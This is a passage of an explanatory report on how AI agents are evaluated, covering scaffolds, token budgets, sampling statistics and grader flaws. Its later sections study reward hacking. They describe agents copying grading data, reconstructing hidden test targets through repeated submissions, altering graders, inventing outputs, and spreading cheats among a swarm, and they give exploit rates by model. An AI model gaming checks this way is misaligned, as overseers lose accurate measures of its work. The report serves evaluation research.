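ARC Prize defends its Standard harness on two grounds. The harness gives every company's model the same interface, so a difference in scores can't come from one company's better software. It also gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions.

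OpenAI replies that evaluators should test models with the settings that people use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning from one action to the next, so a scaffold that discards the reasoning tests them in conditions they weren't trained for. Using the same scaffold for every model is a fair comparison only if the models depend equally on the features it leaves out.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a disagreement over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it did, the comparison was unequal even by ARC Prize's own standard.

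OpenAI's approach has its own drawbacks. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so outsiders can't check what the model carries from one turn to the next. And when each developer uses its best scaffold, the score partly measures engineering effort. For example, Frieder's system, which ran an open model on a single graphics card, reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, but it doesn't show that the open model is better than Astra. The two tests are not directly comparable, and Frieder's result took a great deal of work on the agents' files, the model's compression, the serving software and further training. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

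A scaffold can also make a model's results harder to compare with people's. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a set-up that lets the model write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a path, fight and predict patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

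Every agent score measures a system that includes both the model and its scaffold. Testing models in a common scaffold holds the scaffold constant but doesn't remove its effect on the scores. Which system to test depends on the claim. A company choosing a coding agent should test the complete product it would buy. A researcher who wants to say that one model is better than another needs to run both in several scaffolds and see whether the order holds. If it doesn't, there may be no general answer to which model is better.

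ARC Prize now reports both scores on its leaderboard and labels them. The labels are especially important for claims about progress. Its separate results table shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points. In the Standard harness, the best score rose by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The other 37 points of the apparent rise come from the change of set-up.

### Elicitation and missed capabilities

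Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The evaluator tries different scaffolds, prompts and settings, finds out why runs fail, and fixes the problems that don't reflect the model's ability. OpenAI's two changes, for example, gave GPT-5.6 Sol access to its own earlier thinking but no new knowledge about the games.

Evaluators should choose the scaffold using separate development tasks, then leave it unchanged for the real test. Otherwise, they may pick one that scored well by luck. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good and would each solve half of all tasks in the long run. On a test of 100 tasks, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, by chance. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about eight points, because the same scaffold would score about 50% on fresh tasks.

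Developers can practise on ARC Prize's public games, while ARC Prize runs its verified tests on a semi-private set. Schema scored 95.35% on the public games, which is weaker evidence of how the scaffold would do on unfamiliar games than a score on the semi-private set would be.

If the test uses long runs, the development tasks have to be long too. A team that tunes its scaffold on ten-minute tasks may never see the conversation outgrow the context window, and so won't notice if the scaffold's summaries leave out important details. But long tasks are scarce, and using some for development leaves fewer for the test.

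Poor elicitation is most worrying when evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, because a low score may lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards. For example, a rule might require stronger protections for any model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If those tasks depended on memory as much as the ARC-AGI-3 games do, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold at 13%, but it would score 38%, far above the threshold, with settings that OpenAI's own products already use. After release, anyone with access to the model could go further and build something like Schema without changing the model's weights.

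Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. If an agent completes a dangerous task without outside help, the system has that capability. If it fails, the same model might still succeed with a better scaffold. Evaluators can't try every scaffold, but they can put in at least as much effort as a capable attacker would, test several different designs, and check whether failures come from the model or from broken tools. They should also leave a margin below any threshold to allow for improvements they didn't find.

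METR's comparison found no significant difference in horizons, even though two companies had put much more work into their scaffolds than METR had into fitting its own to any particular model. This makes it less likely that METR had badly underestimated Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 on its software tasks, but it is less reassuring about other kinds of work.

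## Budgets, sample sizes and what they allow one to conclude

Even the best scaffold can't help an agent that runs out of time or tokens. But longer runs cost more, so the evaluator can afford fewer of them. The cost of an evaluation is

total cost = n × k × c

where *n* is the number of tasks, *k* is the number of runs per task and *c* is the average cost of a run. With $15,000, an evaluator can pay for 15,000 runs at $1 each, but only 60 at $250, which is roughly what Claude Opus 4.7's run on gotree cost.

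If the evaluator saves money by cutting runs short, some runs that would have succeeded count as failures, and the score is too low. If the evaluator pays for fewer runs instead, the score depends more on luck. Single questions are usually cheap enough that the evaluator can avoid both problems.

### Slow successes that count as failures

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied how many tokens agents need for 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks of different lengths (*More compute, more capability*, 2026). Tasks that take a person longer needed more tokens, even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could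 complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

It is uncertain exactly how token use grows with task length. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which implies that an hour-long task would use at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. But AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which rises much faster. Evaluators need trial runs before using either to set a budget.

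The token cap has a large effect on time horizons. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the 80% horizon of the leading models was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Evaluators can have a good reason to set a low cap. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) notes that they sometimes limit spending to keep a test hard enough to separate models. It quotes AISI's explanation that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. The 14-hour figure is therefore probably much less certain than the two-hour one.

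Models given the same limit in one unit, such as time, can differ widely in their use of another, such as tokens. Within the eight-hour limit of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5, so a token cap based on Opus 5's needs would probably have cut short many of Sonnet 5's runs. Sonnet 5 also sometimes exceeded the limit on the length of a single response. The Terminal-Bench team had not enabled a setting that allows responses of up to 128,000 tokens, so the model might do better with a different configuration.

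### Scores as a curve over spending

One remedy is to report how the score changes with the budget, as Brown recommends in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) plotted this relationship for seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They recorded how many tokens each run had used when the agent first submitted a correct answer, so the curve's height at five million tokens, for example, is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the scaffold summarised the conversation when it grew too long.

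For five of the benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budget with a larger one. The gains are averages over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
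| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

AISI's summary of this research reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This differs from the first two rows because AISI measured the gain from one million tokens to ten million, while the table starts from the highest budgets in common use. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

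McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, but didn't always need fewer tokens. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, adds that some models now keep improving with more computation per task than they ever used in training. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model's performance levels off at the per-task budget used in training.

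If an agent's score is still rising at the largest token budget, that score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. But it can be hard to tell whether the score is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold for a rising curve at one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget, or 0.3 points for that doubling. Each of their Terminal-Bench curves comes from 430 runs, so two more successes during the last doubling were enough to class a curve as rising.

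These curves also can't fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In half of the runs on the five benchmarks, the scaffold gave the agent feedback on whether each answer was correct, which a user without an answer key couldn't provide. McFadyen and colleagues rescored the other half using only the agent's first or last answer, and success rates were lower on most benchmarks.

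METR also notes that an agent's score partway through a large-budget run may not match what it would score with a smaller budget, because an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. To learn what an agent can do with five million tokens, an evaluator may have to tell it about that limit and run it separately. METR doesn't know how much difference this makes in practice.

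Evaluators can still summarize the curve with a single number. The options in METR's review include the score at a fixed budget, the score where the curve levels off, and the cost of reaching a fixed score. Another option is the cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $50 per success, while one that costs $30 and succeeds 75% of the time costs $40. This measure leaves out the work of finding the successful attempt. If an expert needs an hour to check each attempt, checking takes five hours per success for the first agent and 80 minutes for the second.

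### More tasks or more repeats

After choosing a budget for each run, the evaluator can spend the remaining money on more tasks or on more runs of each task. The better choice depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

Suppose the score is the average over *n* tasks with *k* runs each. Some tasks are easier than others, so a different set of tasks would have given a different score. The variance of the true success rates across tasks is the between-task variance, σ_b². The agent may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If its success rate on a task is *p*, the variance of a single run is *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of this over all tasks is the within-task variance, σ_w². Averaging *k* runs of each task divides the within-task variance by *k*. Averaging over *n* tasks then divides both parts by *n*:

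variance of the score = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs per task reduce only the second.

For example, suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. This resembles METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon. The average success rate is 50%. The between-task variance is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.167, and the within-task variance is (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.083. The evaluator could spend 60 runs in different ways:

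| Design | Between-task part | Within-task part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, one run each | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 6.5 points |
| 10 tasks, six runs each | 0.0167 | 0.0014 | 13.4 points |
| 10 tasks, unlimited runs | 0.0167 | 0 | 12.9 points |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. With 60 tasks, the interval is roughly 37% to 63%. With ten tasks, it is roughly 24% to 76%, and no number of extra runs would narrow it much.

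*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. In the example it is two thirds, so six runs on each of ten tasks are about as informative as one run on each of 14.

Measured results follow the same pattern. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. The models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. These problems needed just a single answer, but METR's agents got the same result on every run for a similar share of tasks.

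The size of the error bar also depends on whether the claim is about only the tasks in the benchmark or about similar tasks in general, because between-task variance matters only for the more general claim. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved ten, and had mixed results on 35. In a session of 512 runs, four per task, the agent's success rate has a standard error of about one percentage point for those 128 tasks and, by the formula above, about three points for similar tasks in general. A common shortcut treats all 512 runs as independent and gives 1.75 points, which is too large for the first claim and too small for the second.

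Two benchmarks from November 2026 calculate uncertainty differently. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests engineering design, calculates its intervals by resampling both tasks and runs. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether research agents can improve themselves, counts only the variation between repeated runs. One of its agents scored 0.5053 ± 0.0058 before trying to improve itself and 0.5090 ± 0.0035 afterwards. This change is too small to distinguish from noise even on the benchmark's own tasks, and the uncertainty about the agent's performance on other tasks is larger.

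Adding tasks is only an option if the evaluator can get them. Suppose a new task costs *c*_t to build and each run costs *c*. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a fixed total cost, the most precise design uses

k = √((σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_t/c))

runs per task. If a long task costs $12,000 to build, perhaps because people spend 120 hours on it at $100 an hour, and each run costs $250, the best number of runs in the example is about five. If each run costs $2,500, it is between one and two. METR's practice of running each task about six times therefore makes sense while its tasks are expensive to build and comparatively cheap to run. Even when one run per task would be most precise, a few repeats are useful because the evaluator can't estimate the within-task variance without them. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task.

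### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs can also answer questions that an average doesn't. Besides pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, evaluators report pass@k, the chance that at least one does. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues give the standard estimators. If an agent succeeds in *s* out of *m* runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

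pass@k = 1 − C(m − s, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(s, k)/C(m, k)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The formulas consider every possible group of *k* runs from the *m* recorded, and count the groups with at least one success or with only successes. With six successes in ten runs, there are 120 groups of three. Only four contain no success, so pass@3 is 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 17%.

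The evaluator has to make these calculations for each task and then average the results. In the example with three kinds of task, pass@3 is 62.5% and pass^3 is 37.5%. Calculating them from the average success rate of 50% would give 87.5% and 12.5%, because this wrongly assumes that every task has a 50% chance of success.

The share of problems a model solves at least once in several attempts can be much higher than the share it solves every time. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The stronger Devstral-2, using a different scaffold, solved 63.5% on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time.

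Pass^k suits a company that needs dependable work, while pass@k suits cases where someone can retry and recognise a success, such as an attacker trying to break into a computer. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, pass@k is the main statistic AISI reports from its pre-release tests of models.

Ten attempts normally use ten times as many tokens as one, so pass@10 and pass@1 compare unequal budgets. McFadyen and colleagues kept the total token budget fixed and compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length. Ten short runs were much more likely to produce at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%), but only slightly more likely on SWE-bench Pro (70% against 67%). On SWE-bench Pro, splitting the budget helped only once the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long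 run, though this result again comes from just 12 problems. An evaluator who replaces long runs with many short ones may therefore underestimate what the best models can do.

### Comparing two agents

To compare two agents, an evaluator should give them the same tasks. If each agent in the example attempted its own set of 60 tasks once, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 9.1 points, and one agent might look better only because its tasks were easier. If both attempt the same 60 tasks and are equally likely to succeed on each one, differences in task difficulty cancel out, and the standard error falls to 5.3 points.

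To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points between two agents, an evaluator would need about 131 tasks. Running each agent once on every task would take 262 runs and cost $65,500 at $250 per run. The evaluator would need more tasks if one agent's advantage varies from task to task. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend making this kind of calculation before the evaluation, while the design can still change.

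Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models after each had made 495 attempts with the same prompt. When they applied paired comparisons to the ranking, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours were too close to separate with 95% confidence, including all the pairs in the top three.

Related tasks increase the uncertainty further. Suppose the 60 tasks consist of 20 families of three, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 tasks then provide about as much information as 30 unrelated ones, and the standard error of a single agent's score rises from 6.5 to 9.1 points. The evaluator can account for this by resampling whole families, as METR does for its time horizons.

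### What ten runs can show

The usual formula for a 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the average of many runs follows a bell curve. With few runs, this can produce nonsense. For nine successes in ten runs, the interval extends from 71% to 109%. For ten failures in ten runs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 0%, which would mean that the agent can never succeed. Other methods, such as the Wilson interval, avoid these problems. For nine successes in ten runs, the Wilson interval extends from 60% to 98%.

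Tests of dangerous capabilities often use small samples. AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The exact 95% confidence intervals for these success rates are 26% to 88% and 7% to 65%, respectively. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The results show that both models can complete the attack, but not which one is better at it.

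Zero successes are even easier to overinterpret. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. This is 5% when *p* is 26%, so ten failures rule out success rates above 26% with 95% confidence. An agent with a 5% success rate would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time. At the same confidence level, ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299, which would cost about $75,000 at $250 per run.

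Evaluators can try to get more from a small sample with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates how success rates vary across tasks and uses that pattern to adjust the estimate for each one. The adjustments are largest for tasks with the fewest runs. The estimate for a task with one success in two attempts might move towards the average for similar tasks, while the estimate for a task with 50 successes in 100 would barely change. The model's intervals also stay between 0% and 100%.

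The results depend on the statistical model's assumptions about the tasks, especially for rare events. Suppose the model assumes that every task has a success rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. An agent with a 50% success rate has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing ten runs in a row, so under this model ten straight failures would mean the task was almost certainly impossible for the agent. That confidence depends on the assumption that no task has a 5% success rate, which a few runs per task can't establish.

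### Stopping early

An evaluator can also save money by ending the evaluation once the result is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces optstop, a tool for this, because some evaluations of leading models now require hundreds of millions of tokens. The tool updates a Bayesian estimate as results arrive, and stops testing a question, or a whole benchmark, when the estimate's interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking (Pilditch, *Knowing When to Stop*, 2026).

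Pilditch tested early stopping in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials and a target interval five percentage points wide. Stopping early would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and changed the score by an average of only 0.6 points. However, all nine settings used single answers, such as responses to GPQA-Diamond questions. With 60 long agent runs, the interval would still be about 28 points wide at the same confidence level, even in the better design with 60 separate tasks, so an evaluator could stop early only by accepting a much less precise estimate.

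Early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare, because the evaluation may end just before the first one. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times its actual width and so keeps testing longer. Pilditch also recommends presenting questions in random order. If an evaluator starts many long runs at once and stops when enough have finished, the sample will include mostly the quick ones.

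If an evaluator checks an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stops as soon as two agents differ, the chance of a false result rises well above 5%, because each check is another opportunity for a difference to appear by chance. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make benchmarks cheaper, describes methods that stay valid however often the evaluator checks. They shorten testing most when one model is clearly better, but comparing two similar models may still take almost the whole benchmark.

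### Estimating rare success from milestones

For tasks that an agent almost never completes, researchers have tried to estimate the success rate from partial progress. They divide the task into stages and start some runs at each stage, with the earlier work already complete. If *p*₁ is the chance of completing the first stage and each later *p* is the chance of completing a stage after the previous ones, then

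chance of completing the task = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m

Suppose a task has five equally long stages, and the agent has a 40% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing the whole task is about 1%, so ten full runs would all fail 90% of the time. For the same money, the evaluator could run each stage ten times. Multiplying the five success rates would usually give an estimate above zero, with a standard error of about one percentage point, compared with three for the full runs.

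The milestone method gives a less random estimate, but it may be biased. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the method underestimated success rates on many realistic tasks. One possible reason is that an agent may solve a task by a route that the task's designers didn't foresee, and it gets no credit for this if it has to pass every milestone.

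The bias can also go the other way. Qwen3-8B made fewer errors on the second half of a long arithmetic task when it started fresh at the midpoint, so multiplying the success rates of the two halves would have overestimated its chance of completing the whole task. An evaluator can check for both kinds of bias on easier tasks, where full runs succeed often enough to measure the true rate directly.

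Milestones also allow partial credit, but the average number of completed steps is a poor guide to the success rate. In The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, an agent that always gets stuck after step 16 never completes the attack. Its average is the same as that of an agent that completes all 32 steps in half of its attempts and none in the rest. Evaluators who report average progress therefore also need to report the number of complete successes.

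## Graders and the agents that exploit them

The calculations so far treat every recorded pass or fail as correct. But a grader can pass work that doesn't do the task or reject work that does. More runs won't fix this, because a grader that misjudges a piece of work once will usually misjudge similar work every time.

Suppose an agent's true success rate is *p*, and the grader passes a share *a* of failed work and rejects a share *b* of successful work. Then

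recorded success rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a grader wrongly fails 5% of successful runs and wrongly passes 5% of failed ones, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 86%, which is close enough for most purposes. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time scores about 7%, and nearly three quarters of its recorded successes are false. False passes therefore distort scores most on tasks that agents rarely complete, which are often the longest.

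The formula treats *a* as a fixed property of the grader, but *a* also depends on the agent, because some agents exploit the grader's weaknesses. Reward hacking is the term for raising the score this way without doing the work the task's designer intended.

### Graders that fail without any cheating

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and used it to audit ten popular benchmarks. The checklist requires both outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent's work exactly when the work completes the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task exactly when the agent has the ability the task should measure. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had weaknesses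 in how they reported results.

Some grading errors were large. In τ-bench's airline tasks, some customers ask for impossible things, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognise and refuse these requests, but the grader also passed an agent that returned nothing. That agent passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any jobs.

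KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast numerical routines. Its grader runs each routine on random inputs and compares the results with a reference, but some inputs are poor tests. For example, the function ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so negative inputs can't distinguish a correct routine from one that always returns zero. Weak tests like this inflated KernelBench scores by 31 percentage points. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

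Graders can reject correct solutions just as often as they accept incorrect ones. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that the graders for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

Rajan measured the opposite error on the same benchmark. He had a language model write patches (changes to a program's code) meant to pass a task's tests without fixing the problem. Each passing patch was then run alongside the reference solution to check whether the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote such a patch for 22.4% of 49 tasks. With the same tests, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote one for an average of 57.8%.

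Some of those differences may be harmless. With Sonnet 5.5, only 21.8% of tasks had a passing patch that mishandled an input mentioned in the problem description. Rajan also looked at 134 public submissions to the benchmark, whose agents presumably were not told to cheat. These agents passed the exploitable tasks 28.6 points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty, but mostly because the exploitable tasks could be passed at all. The tests' weaknesses seem to have raised ordinary scores much less than the 57.8% figure might suggest.

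### Why longer runs offer more opportunities

An agent that answers one question can usually affect only its answer, but one that works for 12 hours can explore its machine, try many approaches and see which ones raise its score. It needs a command line and file access to do the work, and many benchmarks keep their tests or other grading material in the same workspace.

Longer tasks also make shortcuts more attractive. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that had to extract certain records from a large log file. The honest solution takes about eight tool calls, but the agent found grading data containing the answers and copied them in two calls. The same two-call shortcut could have worked on a task that took 800 calls to do honestly.

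Training can encourage agents to exploit graders. In reinforcement learning, developers often reward a model when its work passes automatic tests, so if the tests are faulty, they can end up rewarding faulty work. Rajan examined 873 runs that had passed their tests, taken from the data used to train an open coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the reference solution on a case in the problem description. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and most of the other differences to be harmless, such as a change in formatting.

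Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This is good evidence that later training affects how often a model exploits shortcuts, but the two models' training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

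When several agents share a long job, one agent's exploit can spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents were given a shared record of their teammates' submissions. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been empty. A scaffold that saves failed attempts for later use could therefore preserve an exploit after the grader has caught it.

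### Four hundred submissions to one grader

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team, depends on repeated feedback. Each of its 134 tasks gives the agent at least 12 hours, and the human effort recorded for a task averages 57.2 hours. The agent works in one container and can submit its work to a second, the judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The agent then revises and resubmits. This is realistic, since engineers and researchers also learn from test results and reviews, but the agent also gets information about the hidden tests from every response.

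*EdgeBench* reports that, while the benchmark was being built, an agent reconstructed the hidden targets from its scores on more than 400 submissions. A whole-number score from 0 to 99 can carry at most log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information, so 400 scores could carry up to about 2,650 bits. That is enough in principle to settle 2,650 yes-or-no questions about the hidden answers. A real agent would learn far less, but a test that allows one submission and gives no feedback reveals nothing in this way.

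Another agent's best score was 1,501, while its 311 submissions averaged 484. *EdgeBench* measures progress by the best score so far, which can rise through luck alone and make an agent seem to be learning when it isn't. Suppose an agent's scores vary randomly along a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Its best score will be about 65 after ten submissions, 75 after 100 and 79 after 300, even though the agent never improves.

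Some of the gap between 484 and 1,501 may come from the agent improving rather than from luck, because the average includes early submissions. Rerunning the best submission under new random conditions would show how much of its score was repeatable.

In *EdgeBench*, agents did better in one continuous run than in independent restarts, which suggests that they learned from earlier attempts. If only the number of attempts mattered, restarting would have worked as well, so luck also can't explain all of the results.

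Reusing the same random seeds, the numbers that determine the judge's random choices, lets an agent fit its work to those particular cases. Shao and colleagues note that *EdgeBench* found this too. If the judge instead draws new seeds for every submission and counts only the best score, it rewards agents that submit often and get lucky. An evaluator can avoid both problems by choosing one final submission, running it on several seeds the agent has never seen, and reporting the average.

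### How often agents cheat

Three benchmarks measure reward hacking directly, but they give agents very different opportunities:

| | Reward Hacking Benchmark | BaitBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Tasks | Four families of data and programming tasks, each with six steps | Three prediction tasks with planted shortcuts | 25 scenarios in 11 environments |
| Lowest rate | 0% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
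| Highest rate | 13.9% | 76.1% | 62.8% |

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark records every command and file access and uses fixed rules to identify exploits, such as altering the grader or inventing the output of a skipped step. Each model attempted ten instances of each task family and 35 longer chains of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no detected exploits, while o3 had an exploit rate of 11.8%. These rates don't measure how much exploits inflated the scores, because a run can contain an exploit and still produce correct work.

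*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortcuts in the data instead. In one task, the agent predicts a number for records from different users or devices. The same users appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can score well by looking up a user's earlier results instead of learning a general rule. That lookup fails on a hidden test with new users. Seven agents made 180 runs each, and two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking on average. The rate was 82.5% on the user-lookup task and 16.3% on a task whose data contained nothing to learn.

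The hacking rate was still 54.0% in the half of BaitBench runs that included a rule against relying on shortcuts such as the overlap between users. The rate in the other half is more open to dispute because the agent was told only to maximise the public score, so one that used the overlap could be said to have done what it was asked. In a further check of the runs that both judges had classified as hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their runs.

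The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers newer models. Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times and defined reward hacking more broadly than cheating on a test. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

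A model's exploit rate on one of these benchmarks is a poor guide to its rate on another. Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits in Thaman's standard tasks, but its successor, Opus 4.6, had the highest rate on BaitBench. The gap is so large that it probably has more to do with the tasks than with the change of model. BaitBench's shortcuts look like ordinary data analysis, while many of Thaman's involve tampering with files or inventing results.

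Agents also cheat on tests that were not designed to elicit cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that training methods matter more than capability alone.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They counted a score as misleading only if they had evidence that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result, so an agent that opened a hidden file but never used its contents would not count. They found shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of runs on one science benchmark and on 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab, which includes the sorting-network task. Where they could compare the score with one earned without the shortcut, the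 two differed by 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks.

### Does cheating increase with task length?

Thaman found that exploit rates generally rose as agents had to complete more steps in a row. Rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Length may not be the cause of the jump, because in all four task families the fifth step is also the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can't confirm its work before submitting. The sample is also small. With five chains per model at each length, the average rate of 8.1% for five-step chains represents about five of 65 chains, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 17%. All of these runs had a 15-minute limit, so they provide no direct evidence about runs lasting hours.

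Thaman's comparison of standard and hard tasks is more convincing. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but offered the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from an average of 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0% to 1.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. Length may not explain all of the increase, because the hard tasks also differed in other ways.

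The evidence from METR's longer tasks is consistent with this but less direct. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-generated summary of a METR risk assessment, says 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. When METR later removed the cheating runs from its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, several long tasks had no runs left.

Cheating plausibly increases with task length, but no one has run the experiment that would settle the question. Evaluators would need versions of the same task that take minutes, hours and days, with the same shortcuts and kind of grader in each. They would also need to report cheating both per run and per hour, because an agent with a constant chance of cheating in each hour would cheat in more of its long runs even if length had no effect on its behaviour.

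### When suspicious runs decide the result

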